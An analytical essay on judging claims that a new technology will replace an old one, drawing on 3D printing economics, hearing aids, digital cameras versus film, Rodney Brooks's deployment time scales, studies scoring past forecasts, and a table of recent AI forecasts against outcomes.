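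Hopkinson and Dickens (2003), in *Analysis of Rapid Manufacturing*, compared the cost of moulding two plastic parts with the cost of printing them by three methods. Laser sintering, the powder method, was cheaper than moulding for runs of up to about 14,000 units of one part and 600 of the other, according to *Survey on Additive Manufacturing, Cloud 3D Printing and Services* (2017). These results assumed that the printer made the same part all year, with a full chamber, for 90 percent of all hours. The machine cost was then €0.52 for each copy of one of the parts, a small lever. A later study by Ruffo and colleagues assumed that the machine ran only 57 percent of the time, which by itself would raise that cost to €0.83, because the cost of the machine is spread over fewer parts.

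NIST, the US government's measurement institute, reviewed studies of what 3D printing costs in 2014. One of them compared printed and moulded versions of a lamp holder. The printed version cost €1.18 or €1.32, depending on the machine. The moulded one cost €6.39 in a run of 5,000 and €0.40 in a run of 500,000, mostly because the larger run spread the cost of the mould over more parts.

Franchetti and Kress calculated a break-even run of 187 units for a plastic car housing 20 centimetres long. They also cite an earlier calculation for metal aircraft landing gear, in which printing became more expensive than casting after 42 units. In *What is the 3D Printing vs Injection Molding Cost-per-Unit Breakeven?*, Xometry, a company that sells both printed and moulded parts, uses the example of a drone leg. Printing costs about $24 a leg, moulding costs about $3 in runs of more than 8,000, and Xometry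 advises customers to consider moulding after 250. Using the formula, those figures imply a mould cost of a little over $5,000.

| Part | Break-even run | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft landing gear (metal) | 42 | Franchetti and Kress |
| Car housing | 187 | Franchetti and Kress |
| Drone leg | about 250 | Xometry |
| Two plastic parts | about 600 and 14,000 | *Survey on Additive Manufacturing, Cloud 3D Printing and Services* |
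| Lamp holder | 73,000 to 87,000 | NIST |

The results differ by a factor of 2,000, partly because the parts differ in size. More than a thousand levers fit into a sintering machine at once, so the cost of a build is spread across them, while a large housing may take up a printer for hours. The break-even run reported for one part is therefore a poor guide to another's. But even 87,000 is a short run for bottles or electrical plugs, which manufacturers make by the million.

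### Speed, strength and approval

The formula leaves out time. The car housing took 2.4 hours to print, and the moulded version took half a minute to cool. If cooling were the only delay, a manufacturer would need 288 printers to keep up with one moulding machine. At $5,000 each, they would cost $1.44 million, compared with $300,000 for the most expensive moulding machine on Franchetti and Kress's list. For a run of ten housings, the printer is faster, because the mould would take days to prepare.

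Printed parts are often weaker between layers than within them, so a hook printed upright may snap under a load that the same hook printed on its side would hold. The layers also leave fine ridges. Manufacturers can remove these with abrasives or chemicals and redrill holes to make them accurate, but this adds labour to every part.

During the fidget spinner craze of 2017, an industry insider asked in *After the Honeymoon* why so many people were printing the toys and hardly anyone was making much money from them. The answer given was that the machines were too slow and unreliable and the surfaces too rough. Fidget spinners were a fair test of 3D printing because they are small and simple, and the sudden demand should have favoured a method that needs no mould.

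Makers of aircraft parts and medical implants must also prove that each part is sound. NIST noted that the industry needed standard methods for checking a printed part's accuracy, surface finish and fine detail. Aerospace companies have since worked hard on this, and space, defence and medicine are now among the strongest markets for printed metal.

Printing also has advantages that the formula leaves out. A complicated shape costs no more to print than a simple one, and a printer can make a hundred different parts as cheaply as a hundred copies of one part. Filemon Schöffer, co-founder of the parts marketplace 3D Hubs, told Digital Engineering 24/7 that metal printing becomes competitive when a designer can merge 30 to 50 or more parts into one, or when no other method can make the shape. His company sold parts made by several methods, so he had less reason than a printer manufacturer to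 favour printing.

### Hearing aids

Every custom hearing aid needs a shell that fits one person's ear, so the cost of a mould can't be spread over many copies. Manufacturers tried and failed to print shells in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 2001 two Danish students built a scanner that could capture the shape, and the next year a German company launched a printing material that was safe against the skin. Phonak, which soon became the largest producer, bought a suitable printer in 2005. The new method cut the work from nine steps to three: scan, model and print.

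By about 2007 the hearing aid industry had switched to 3D printing. *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?* (Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta, 2019) says that the switch took fewer than 500 days and that nearly all hearing aids are now 3D printed. It cites one observer who found that no company that kept to the old method survived. The 500 days cover only the last part of the switch, since another large producer, GN ReSound, started exploring the technology in 2002 and had moved 90 percent of its production by 2008. Starkey, an American manufacturer, prints 98 percent of its hearing aids, according to the US International Trade Commission.

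The old way of making custom shells is completely obsolete, but the printers make only the shells, and technicians still have to fit the electronics inside. The printers also went into factories. Six companies had controlled about 99 percent of the market for some fifteen years, and the switch to printing did not change that. Printing at scale requires scanners, software and skilled staff as well as a printer, which costs around $150,000.

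### What happened to trade

If printing moves production close to the customer, trade in hearing aids should have fallen after 2007. Freund and colleagues tested this with export figures for 117 countries from 1995 to 2016. They compared the change in hearing aid exports after 2007 with the change in exports of similar high-tech instruments, assuming the two would otherwise have moved together. Hearing aid exports were 58 percent higher than expected on that assumption, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of about 16 to 115 percent.

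They also built an artificial comparison for each of 33 exporting countries by mixing the country's other instrument exports in proportions that had matched its hearing aid exports before the switch. This method gave almost the same increase, 56 percent, but when the researchers pretended that other products had switched, a gap that large appeared 12 percent of the time.

Anything else that affected only hearing aids, such as the mergers of several producers around 2006, would also show up as an effect of printing. *Is 3D printing a threat to global trade?* (Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta, 2022), the published version of the study, partly addresses this problem by using the different dates at which producers switched to printing. It estimates that exports rose by roughly 80 percent and finds no sign that production moved closer to customers.

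The likely reason is that printing made hearing aids better and cheaper. The average price of hearing aids imported into the United States fell by about a quarter after 2007. Among Americans over 70 with hearing loss, the share who used one had stayed at about 26 percent for years, but it rose to 32 percent by 2013. Hearing aids are also light, so sending one abroad costs little compared with its price.

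Freund and colleagues found that trade also grew across 35 other products that manufacturers partly print, but it grew less for heavier goods, and they think printing could reduce trade in bulky ones. Production could still move closer to customers if printers become easier for local producers or consumers to use, as UC San Diego's *Despite Fears, 3D Printing Has Positive Effects on Global Trade* points out.

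The bank changed its mind partly because of this research. ING (2021) estimated that printed goods made up 0.1 percent of world manufacturing and forecast that they would reach 5 percent by about 2040, with world trade 4.5 percent lower than it would otherwise be. In its faster scenario four years earlier, printing accounted for half of manufacturing by the same date. ING judged printing uncompetitive for uniform goods such as rubbish bags, bottles and plugs, and noted that dentists had not begun printing crowns in their surgeries, as some people had expected. The British company Renishaw prints crowns in a factory and exports them to dental laboratories.

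### Printers at home

A household usually needs only one of each thing, but it doesn't need a printer to avoid paying for a mould. A family that wants a coat hook can buy one from a factory that has spread the mould's cost over a million hooks, while the cost of the family's own printer would be spread over very few objects. A family that bought Pettis's $2,200 printer and made 20 things a year for five years would pay $22 for each before buying any plastic. The engineer in the desert is better off printing because a delivery there is slow and expensive, whereas most people live near a shop.

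Growth was already slowing when Pearce called the technology ready for the average consumer. Sales of printers under $5,000 grew by an average of 346 percent a year from 2008 to 2011 but by only 46 percent in 2012, according to Wohlers Associates' *Wohlers Report 2013 Reveals Continued Growth in 3D Printing and Additive Manufacturing* (2013), published two months before he spoke. Most buyers were hobbyists, engineering students and schools. Mic's *What's Next For 3-D Printing, From the Man Who's Making It Happen* reported that in 2013 the industry sold 72,503 desktop printers and about 60 percent of MakerBot's sales went to professionals such as architects and engineers.

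Forecasters expected sales to keep doubling. In October 2014 Gartner predicted that the world would buy 2.3 million 3D printers of all kinds in 2018, and a year later it predicted 5.6 million for 2019. It estimated that 244,533 were sold in 2015. But 3D Systems stopped selling the Cube, its home printer, at the end of that year, and journalists who had predicted a factory on every desktop began to write about disappointment. This was the mid-2010s bust in the hype about 3D printing, though Gartner's estimates show unit sales still rising.

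3D printer sales passed a million a year only in 2022 or 2023. 3D Printing Journal, the source of these comparisons, estimated 2025 sales at between one and two million. That is one writer's figure and may be too low, since demand for cheap printers has been strong. Sales have revived to at least four times their 2015 level. But at a million printers a year, it would take about 130 years to supply the roughly 130 million households in the United States, even if no other country bought any.

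### Revenue forecasts and results

Forecasts of the industry's revenue did much better. In its 2013 report, Wohlers Associates, a consulting firm that has tracked the industry for three decades, counted $2.2 billion in sales of machines, materials and printing services in 2012. It forecast $10.8 billion for 2021. Actual revenue that year was more than $15.2 billion (Geiselman, 2022, *Additive manufacturing shifts toward production*). Revenue had passed the forecast at least a year early, reaching nearly $12.8 billion in 2020 (Wohlers Associates, 2021, *New Wohlers Report 2021 Finds 7.5% Growth in Additive*). It grew 24 percent a year from 2012 to 2021, compared with the 19 percent implied by the forecast.

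The additive manufacturing market was worth $24.2 billion in 2025, according to Wohlers Associates' *New Wohlers Report 2026 Values Additive Manufacturing Market at $24.2B* (2026). AM Research uses a narrower definition and so put it at $16 billion in *3D Printing Market Hits $16B in 2025 as Growth Picks Up Again*. Both firms found that the market grew by between 10 and 11 percent, about half the rate before the pandemic.

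Some revenue forecasts for 3D printing were too high. Digital Engineering 24/7's *Additive Manufacturing Industry Grew 23 Percent in 2022* reports that SmarTech, now AM Research, counted $13.5 billion for 2022 and forecast $25 billion for 2025. The forecast was 56 percent above the company's own later count for 2025. Claims about replacement were much further off. For example, in a survey described in the World Economic Forum's *Technology Tipping Points* (2016), more than eight in ten executives and experts expected printers to make 5 percent of consumer products by 2025.

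| Forecast | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wohlers: revenue of $10.8 billion in 2021 | 2013 | $15.2 billion |
| Lux: revenue of $8.4 billion in 2025 | 2013 | $16 billion to $24.2 billion |
| SmarTech: revenue of $25 billion in 2025 | 2023 | $16 billion by the same firm's count |
| Gartner: 5.6 million printers sold in 2019 | 2015 | Under 1 million |
| Executives and experts: 5% of consumer products by 2025 | by 2016 | About 0.1% of all manufactured goods in 2021 |
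| ING: half of manufactured goods by 2040 or 2060 | 2017 | ING cut it to 5% by about 2040 |

Wohlers forecast the size of the young 3D printing industry from its past growth, which had averaged 25 percent a year for 25 years. The forecast did not depend on factories losing customers. An industry can multiply its revenue elevenfold, as 3D printing did between 2012 and 2025, and still be tiny compared with conventional manufacturing.

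3D printing revenue in 2025 was about 0.2 percent of world manufacturing by Wohlers's count and 0.13 percent by AM Research's. These shares are based on a value of about $12 trillion for world manufacturing, since 3D Printing Industry, a trade news site, valued half of it at more than $6 trillion when it reported ING's forecast in 2017. The comparison is rough because revenue includes printers and software as well as parts, and leaves out much of the value of parts that companies print for themselves. World manufacturing has also grown since 2017, which would make the share smaller. Companies that print parts for others, which are also factories, receive 48 percent of the revenue.

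ING's reduced forecast may still be too high. Printing's share of manufacturing would have to grow by about 23 percent a year to go from 0.1 percent in 2021 to 5 percent in 2040. If printing revenue kept growing at the 10.9 percent that Wohlers measured for 2025, and the rest of manufacturing did not grow, the share would be about 1 percent in 2040.

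## How to tell a lasting limit from a temporary one

To tell a lasting limit from a temporary one in advance, a forecaster needs to know what kind of limit is holding the new technology back and how fast that limit is changing. High cost kept digital cameras from competing with film in 1995 but stopped doing so within eight years, whereas it kept printed parts from competing with moulded ones for at least a decade after 2014.

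A capability limit is something the old technology does that the new one cannot do, or cannot do at an acceptable cost, reliability or level of trust. What counts as acceptable depends on the user, and a shortcoming that no user minds is not a limit. In the mid-1990s, a rough digital picture was acceptable to a newspaper photographer but not to a studio photographer. It reached the newspaper office quickly, and newsprint would have hidden much of the extra detail in a better picture.

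### Five kinds of limit

Some limits come from a physical law or a design trade-off, and engineers could remove them only by giving up something else that users want. Such a limit still holds if a calculation shows that it applies to every design, or if every proposed fix gives up what made the technology worth having. It is weakening if somebody builds a version that avoids the trade-off. Bitcoin's limit of a few payments a second comes from a trade-off, because bigger blocks would fit more payments but leave fewer people able to check them.

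To judge a cost limit, a forecaster needs several years of prices and an explanation of why they moved. If prices fell for a reason that will continue, the limit is probably temporary. If one ingredient costs more than the old technology's finished product, the limit will hold until that ingredient gets cheaper. Plastic for 3D printing costs nearly nineteen times as much per kilogram as plastic for moulding, so faster printers alone would not make printed bottles competitive.

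Reliability can be judged only in ordinary use, and the count of failures has to include those that a person corrected. Engineers are overcoming the limit if failures per thousand uses drop steadily as use grows, but not if new kinds of failure appear as fast as they fix the old ones. Ernst Dickmanns's van could drive itself down a motorway in 1987, but roadworks and pedestrians kept driverless cars out of ordinary service for another thirty years.

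Limits of trust and institutions depend on laws, contracts and habits. A legislature can suddenly tighten or loosen a law, so a trend line is poor evidence of whether these limits will last. Better evidence is what the rules require, who is liable when something goes wrong, and whether anyone is trying to change the rules. Swedish shops were steadily giving up cash until a 2026 law required food shops and pharmacies to accept it.

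Finally, the new technology may work, but people may not want it enough to switch. This lack of demand protects the old technology just as well as being better at something would. The best evidence is what people do when price is no obstacle. El Salvador gave its citizens a free payment app and $30 in bitcoin, and fewer than one adult in ten kept paying in bitcoin. If people who got a technology free later pay for it themselves, the limit is weakening.

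### A procedure

1. **Restate the claim so that someone can check it.** It needs a function, a group of users, a measure and a date.
2. **List what the incumbent does that the demonstration did not show.** People who use the incumbent every day are the best source, because they know the awkward cases.
3. **Classify each gap** as one of the five kinds, and cross out any that users don't mind.
4. **Measure how fast each remaining gap is closing.** The target is what users need, which may be far below the best that the incumbent can do.
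5. **Write down in advance what would change your mind**, with a number and a date.

### Digital photography against film

Steve Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, which dominated the film business, finished the first portable digital camera in 1975. It recorded 10,000 pixels in black and white. According to *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (Vinokurova and Kapoor, 2025), Kodak decided not to sell it because customers showed little interest in looking at photographs on a television, the pictures were coarse and the camera would have been expensive. All three reasons were sound in 1975. In 1981 Kodak's head of market intelligence, Vince Barabba, studied the likely adoption curves of film and digital photography and found that digital could replace Kodak's existing business (*How Kodak Failed*, Global News Siliguri, 2018).

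Well-informed people still doubted that digital photography would replace film a quarter of a century later. J. Peter Zelten had spent his career in electronic imaging and built a database of digital cameras for his master's thesis at MIT. In *Digital Photography and the Dynamics of Technology Innovation* (2002), he judged it unlikely that digital would fully displace film in the foreseeable future. Digital cameras outsold film cameras worldwide that year. The University of Tokyo's *From film to digital* also dates the change to around 2002, using camera makers' shipment figures.

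| Year | Camera | Pixels | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Sasson's prototype | 10,000 | Not for sale |
| 1981 | Sony Mavica prototype | 279,300 | About $660 (Sony's estimate) |
| 1986 | Canon RC701 | 380,000 | $2,595 |
| 1991 | Kodak DCS, for professionals | More than 1 million | $20,000 to $25,000 |
| 1995 | Kodak DC40 | 380,000 | Just under $1,000 |
| 1998 | Several compact cameras | 1 million | Under $1,000 |
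| 2001 | Ordinary family cameras | 1 to 3 million | $200 to $400 |
| 2007 | Ordinary family cameras | 5 to 6 million | About $200 or less |

The figures up to 1991 come mostly from Vinokurova and Kapoor, those for 1995 to 2001 from Zelten, and the last row from DIReporter's *Print Behavior Continues to Change; Digicams Sales Holding Steady* (2007).

Suppose a manager at a film company had followed the procedure at the end of 1998. A checkable version of the claim would have been that by 2005 most new cameras sold in the United States, excluding single-use ones, would be digital. The manager's list of what film did better might have looked like this. Most of the evidence comes from Zelten and dates from about 2001.

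| What film did better | Kind of limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finer detail | Cost | A 35mm frame holds the equivalent of 10 to 14 million pixels, but 1 million is enough for an ordinary 4-by-6-inch print |
| Wider range of light and dark | Design trade-off | Film covers about 4,000 to 1 and sensors 1,000 or 2,000 to 1, but a typical family scene needs less than 256 to 1 |
| Cheap cameras | Cost | Most film cameras in use in the 1980s had cost under $50 |
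| No computer needed | Demand | Only half of American households had internet access in 2001 |
| Pictures hard to fake | Trust | Film companies raised this with police forces and insurers, and it delayed their switch |
| Prints that last | Reliability | Inkjet prints fade, and computer disks go out of use within years |

The manager could have crossed out the first two rows, because sales had already shown how much quality people wanted. In 1992 Kodak launched the Photo CD, which stored scans of a customer's film at about 18 million pixels each. Kodak hoped it would make the coarser pictures from rival digital cameras unacceptable, but it never became popular with consumers. Single-use cameras, which cost a few dollars and had one fixed exposure setting, took more than a fifth of all pictures on film by about 2001. Families evidently cared more about convenience than detail. Zelten knew all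 this and even described film as better than its users needed, yet he still listed its higher quality among the reasons it would survive.

That left price as the main obstacle, and the manager could have measured how fast it was falling. A camera costing just under $1,000 had 380,000 pixels in 1995 and a million in 1998, so the price per million pixels had fallen from about $2,600 to $1,000, or 28 percent a year. Market researchers had compared electronic cameras unfavourably with video cameras, which cost $500. At 28 percent a year, the price of a million-pixel camera would fall to $500 around the end of 2000. Zelten found that electronic cameras spread beyond early adopters in 2000, and that businesses such as insurers left film quickly once the cameras cost about $500.

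The manager also had a reason to expect the fall to continue. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak’s Decline* explains that digital cameras depended on general-purpose semiconductors. Manufacturers were improving those for computers and telephones regardless of camera sales. Printer plastic has no comparable market lowering its price.

The same calculation would have misled the manager three years earlier. Between 1986 and 1995 the price of a 380,000-pixel camera fell by only about 10 percent a year, and at that rate a million-pixel camera would not have reached $500 until about 2011. A forecaster therefore has to measure the rate again every year or so, because relying on an old measurement can be worse than having none.

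Some measurements did give a useful answer earlier. Sasson's colleagues kept asking when his camera would be ready for consumers, so he asked Kodak's laboratories how many pixels would match 110 film, the worst consumer format he could think of. They told him two million in colour, which was 200 times what he had, or 7.6 doublings. Using Moore's law, he estimated 15 to 20 years. By his account in PetaPixel's *How Steve Sasson Invented the Digital Camera*, Kodak's first digital camera came 18 years later, which fits the consumer models of the mid-1990s rather than the professional DCS of 1991. Sasson reasonably calls the forecast lucky, because the DC40 had less than a fifth of the pixels he was aiming for and family cameras reached two million only around 2000. But he was right to choose the worst film that people were happy to buy as his target.

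Another early sign was the number of users who already saved money by switching. In 1994 a digital studio camera cost about $20,000 but saved $40 to $50 a picture in scanning, so it paid for itself after 400 to 500 pictures. As the price fell, it took fewer pictures to recover the cost, and switching became worthwhile for more people.

For families, film was cheaper per print, but digital could be cheaper per picture taken. In 2001, developing a roll of 24 pictures with two prints of each cost $6 to $9, or 13 to 19 cents a print, while a print from a digital file cost 39 to 49 cents. Film users paid at least 25 cents for every picture taken, good or bad, plus the price of the film. Someone who printed only one digital picture in four paid about 11 cents for each picture taken.

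For the last step, the manager might have written, "I will drop this forecast if no million-pixel camera sells for under $500 by the end of 2001, or if film cameras still outsell digital ones in 2005." Neither condition was met. DIReporter's figures for the United States show 14.2 million film cameras and 9 million digital ones sold in 2002, digital ahead from 2003, and a projected 2 million film and 23 million digital for 2007. In the Fisher-Pry formula, these figures give a k of about 0.6, a slightly faster rate than when detergent replaced soap.

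Even then, the industry underestimated how fast film cameras would decline. Imaging Resource (2006) reported that the camera makers' association expected shipments of film cameras to shrink by 38 percent in 2006, but they fell by 67 percent in the first seven months. Sales of film also fell, by 157 million units in 2004 to 438 million, according to vLex's *Photographic Equipment and Supplies*.

Kodak was right about digital photography, but its digital business lost money until 2003, and the company filed for bankruptcy in 2012. A securities analyst who called its spending a "10-year panic in electronic photography" was correct about the losses.

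### Rodney Brooks's four time scales

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that people make bad forecasts because they confuse processes that run at different speeds. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, he describes four:

- A research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. Afterwards there is often a gold rush, with major variations on the idea every six months or so.
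- Hype can appear within a year. Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and a year later nearly every AI advertisement on them was about agents.
- Deployment at scale typically takes 20 years or more even for software, which costs nothing to copy, and longer for hardware.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale. His examples include domestic electricity, commercial aviation and shipping containers.

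Deployment can move more slowly than a rush of laboratory research might lead people to expect. *Deployment at scale takes decades*, an earlier essay by Brooks, describes work he did 40 years ago that is now important for drones and mobile robots but took 30 years to start becoming practical.

Digital photography fits his estimate for research. Bell Labs developed the type of sensor Sasson used in 1969, and Kodak built one with more than a million pixels in 1986. Digital photography does not fit his estimate for deployment. Consumer digital cameras went on sale in the United States in 1994 and made up about 92 percent of the projected camera market in 2007. That took thirteen years, and cameras are hardware. Makers of hearing aids moved to printed shells in about five years, and detergent displaced most soap in under nine.

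Phones then did much the same to digital cameras. Shipments fell from 121 million in 2010 to about 8 million in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Digital Camera Shipments Increased Last Year for the First Time Since 2017* (2025). In all of these cases the new technology did a familiar job for the same users, who could switch one at a time without waiting for roads, wiring or ports to be rebuilt. Twenty years or more is a reasonable starting estimate for technologies that need such rebuilding, but too long for many simple substitutions.

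The lengths also depend on the start and end dates chosen. Brooks counts Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991, as taking until 2012, when Microsoft adopted it. But Microsoft sold the main rival, so it had more reason than most to resist it. Digital photography took 27 years to outsell film counting from Sasson's prototype, but eight counting from the first digital camera that consumers could buy for under $1,000.

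These fast cases do not test Brooks's estimate of 50 years, because none of them reshaped the economy. Tractors, which changed farming and farm employment, took about 50 years to replace horses in America. Brooks bases his estimate on a list of examples, not a systematic count, so it is best read as a rough guide. It also does not apply directly to most obsolescence claims. Film, for example, disappeared from ordinary use without changing the wider economy, and the claim that AI will replace programmers concerns one occupation.

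A reader asked Brooks whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps to ten years for generative AI. Brooks called this the mistake of thinking "this time is different", but gave no measurements. The cases here offer him some support, since detergent replaced soap around 1950 and digital cameras replaced film cameras around 2003 at nearly the same speed. But two cases are too few to settle the question, and a technology that spreads over the existing internet may well behave differently.

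### When sceptics name one more limit

Enthusiasts have a point when they complain that a sceptic can always find another limit when one disappears, because every new technology differs from the old one in countless ways. Zelten's forecast that digital photography would not "fully" displace film, for example, holds as long as any photographers use film, and some still do.

In 2018 Brooks predicted that driverless taxi services would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028, and he meant cars that needed no human help. Waymo relies on remote staff and on gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. Early in 2025 Brooks introduced a category called "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like something he had said would take much longer but differ from what people had promised. He wanted to go on claiming accuracy in such cases, but the forecaster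 decides afterwards which achievements belong in the category.

In the summer of 2026 he announced that he would count services like Waymo's, as long as there was no safety driver in the front seats. This made his prediction easier to disprove, but he still expected to win, since Waymo had served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

The remote staff who support driverless taxis matter to a prediction that taxi companies will need fewer workers, but not to a prediction that passengers will ride without a driver. A new objection deserves attention if it concerns what the technology was predicted to do and some users are refusing the technology because of it.

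Scoring each prediction as its author wrote it, on the date it gave, prevents most of the trouble. Anyone may name a new limit afterwards, but that starts a new prediction with its own measure and date, and the old one still counts as a miss. People may change an existing test only if the change makes it harder for them to be proved right. The rule also applies to enthusiasts. Jack Dorsey's forecast for Bitcoin still has to be scored in March 2028, whatever Bitcoin's supporters now say about its value as savings.

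## How often predictions of replacement come true

A new prediction is easier to judge if we know how often similar ones have come true, but that rate depends on which past predictions count as similar.

### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. The base rate is the share of those past cases that had that outcome. If 30 of 100 past predictions of replacement came true, the base rate is 30 percent, and a forecaster who knows nothing else about a new prediction should give it a 30 percent chance.

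The base rate depends on which class of technologies a forecaster counts. All the firms in Edwin Mansfield's study eventually adopted all twelve industrial innovations he examined, a base rate of 100 percent. By *The Economist*'s rough estimate, about four in ten of the technologies that fall into Gartner's "trough of disillusionment" recover. Mansfield's figure is no use for forecasting, because he chose innovations that had already turned out to be major. A forecaster needs a class that someone could have defined when each prediction was made.

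A narrow class of past cases resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer examples. The automatic lift, which replaced the lift operator, is a good match for the driverless taxi, but it is only one case.

Adding detail about the new technology can make a forecast worse. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested models that forecast whether a technology's best performance would advance in a given year, using 2,393 predictions per model for 2005 to 2023. Models that used only the past record of best performance did better in most years than models that also used twenty measures of the products on sale. The extra data also made the models overconfident: advances they rated as likely happened less often than they predicted.

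### Three failures chosen because they failed

Suppose people have made 200 predictions of replacement, and a writer thinks it equally likely that 10, 50 or 90 percent of them failed. If she picks three at random and all three failed, she has learned a lot about the failure rate. She learns almost nothing by searching for three failures and finding them, because there would be 20 to find even if only 10 percent had failed.

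| True failure rate | Chance that three random picks all failed | Chance of finding three failures by looking for them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 12.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 72.9% | Nearly 100% |

If three predictions picked at random all failed, she should put the chance that the true failure rate is 90 percent at about 85 percent (0.729 divided by 0.855, the sum of the three chances). If she found the three by searching for failures, that chance is still one in three.

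The predictions of a cashless society, Bitcoin as the world's currency and a 3D printer in every home are famous partly because they didn't come true. It is a mistake to cite them as evidence that AI will not replace programmers, or to cite tractors, detergent and digital cameras as evidence that it will, because both sets of examples are chosen for how they turned out. Such cases can show how a prediction fails or succeeds, which a base rate cannot.

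### Scoring old technology forecasts

To avoid this selection effect, a researcher can score every forecast on an old list. In 1967 Herman Kahn, a military strategist, and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" by 2000. Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports how eight experts rated each forecast, from 1 (remarkable, and it happened) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower.

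*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. About 80 percent passed in computers and communication, but half or fewer passed in each of the other eight fields. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. Albright suggested that computers were easier to forecast because their falling costs and rising power were already visible in 1967.

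Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected about that many to come true. He adds that it is hard to say how good the 45 percent result is, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list. The result also depends on how safe the forecasts were.

Kott and Perconti (2018) report the most encouraging result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected forecasts for about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel, and reduced them to 81 statements such as "a mortar round will be precision guided". Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements for accuracy from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, computing and communications averaged 0.87,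 and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, much the same pattern that Albright found.

Kott and Perconti made several choices that probably raised the score. They left out statements too vague to assess, and they counted a technology as available if anyone in any developed country had a tested system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally. They also counted only the forecasts people made, so technologies that arrived without being predicted did not lower the score, which they call a profound limitation. Other factors could have lowered it. The scoring took place before 2020, so a few technologies may have had too little time, and deleting caveats, so that "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", could push the score either way. Both helped run the Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts are useful,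 though they published all 81 statements for others to check.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues used a much stricter test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). The error could be no more than 30 percent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 passed only if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. The researchers found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early.

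In a fourth study, Parente and Anderson-Parente revisited in 2011 18 mental health care scenarios from 1981. The forecasters had predicted that nine would happen and nine would not.

| Study | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | up to 33 | Judges' average rating was "good" or better | about 45% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 | The scenario happened, or didn't, as predicted | 72% |
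| Fye and colleagues | 1 to 10 | The event happened close to the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | The event happened close to the predicted year | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | The technology existed somewhere by 2020 | 76% |

The gap between 14 and 76 percent comes at least partly from the scoring rules. The measured accuracy of technology forecasts depends on whether a forecast has to get the date right.

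### Existing and replacing

None of these studies measures how often replacement predictions come true. Most of the forecasts they cover say that something will exist or happen, which is easier to get right than saying that people will abandon what they use now. One forecast in Kott and Perconti's study was that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. Six of the eight assessors who scored it gave it full marks because such systems existed. They were right by the study's rules, but a forecast that unmanned tanks would replace crewed ones would have been wrong, because armies still put crews in almost all their tanks.

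No study of comparable size seems to have scored replacement claims specifically. The closest research is on what new technologies did to old ones. Sood and Tellis followed 36 technologies in seven markets to test the theory of disruption, which holds that a new technology that looks inferior at first can overtake the leading one while established firms ignore it. They found that such technologies rarely brought down the established firms, and that many rival technologies continued to coexist. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A new look at older technologies* gives pagers and fountain pens as examples of products that survived in small markets after their successors arrived, and adds that a new technology can reveal customers who value what the old one does.

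This suggests that complete replacement is less common than the success of new technologies. But the study covered 36 technologies in seven particular markets and counted outcomes rather than predictions, so it can't be used as a base rate for claims that one technology will completely replace another.

### Forecasts that were too low

*The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but notes that computers and wireless telephones surprised even some of the people who developed them.

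Solar power is the best-documented recent case. In 2010 the main scenario in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected that the world would have 180 gigawatts of solar panels by 2024. The world passed that level in early 2015 and had more than 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. Starting from about 40 gigawatts at the end of 2010, capacity was projected to grow 11 percent a year but grew about 32 percent. The agency, which advises governments on energy, says that its scenarios show where existing and announced policies would lead and are not forecasts. But governments and companies used them as forecasts, and later editions kept projecting roughly flat yearly installations even as installations rose.

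Even so, solar panels supplied only about 7 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. The agency's projection was more than ten times too low, but a prediction that solar power would make coal obsolete by then would also have been wrong.

### Benjamin Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

Forecasts of AI have recently been too low as well. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer on AI and careers, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He scored his own forecasts alongside those of AI researchers, company leaders, the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Many of the numbers come from LEAP, a panel he joined in August 2025.

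| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks, by the time people need for them, that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
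| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

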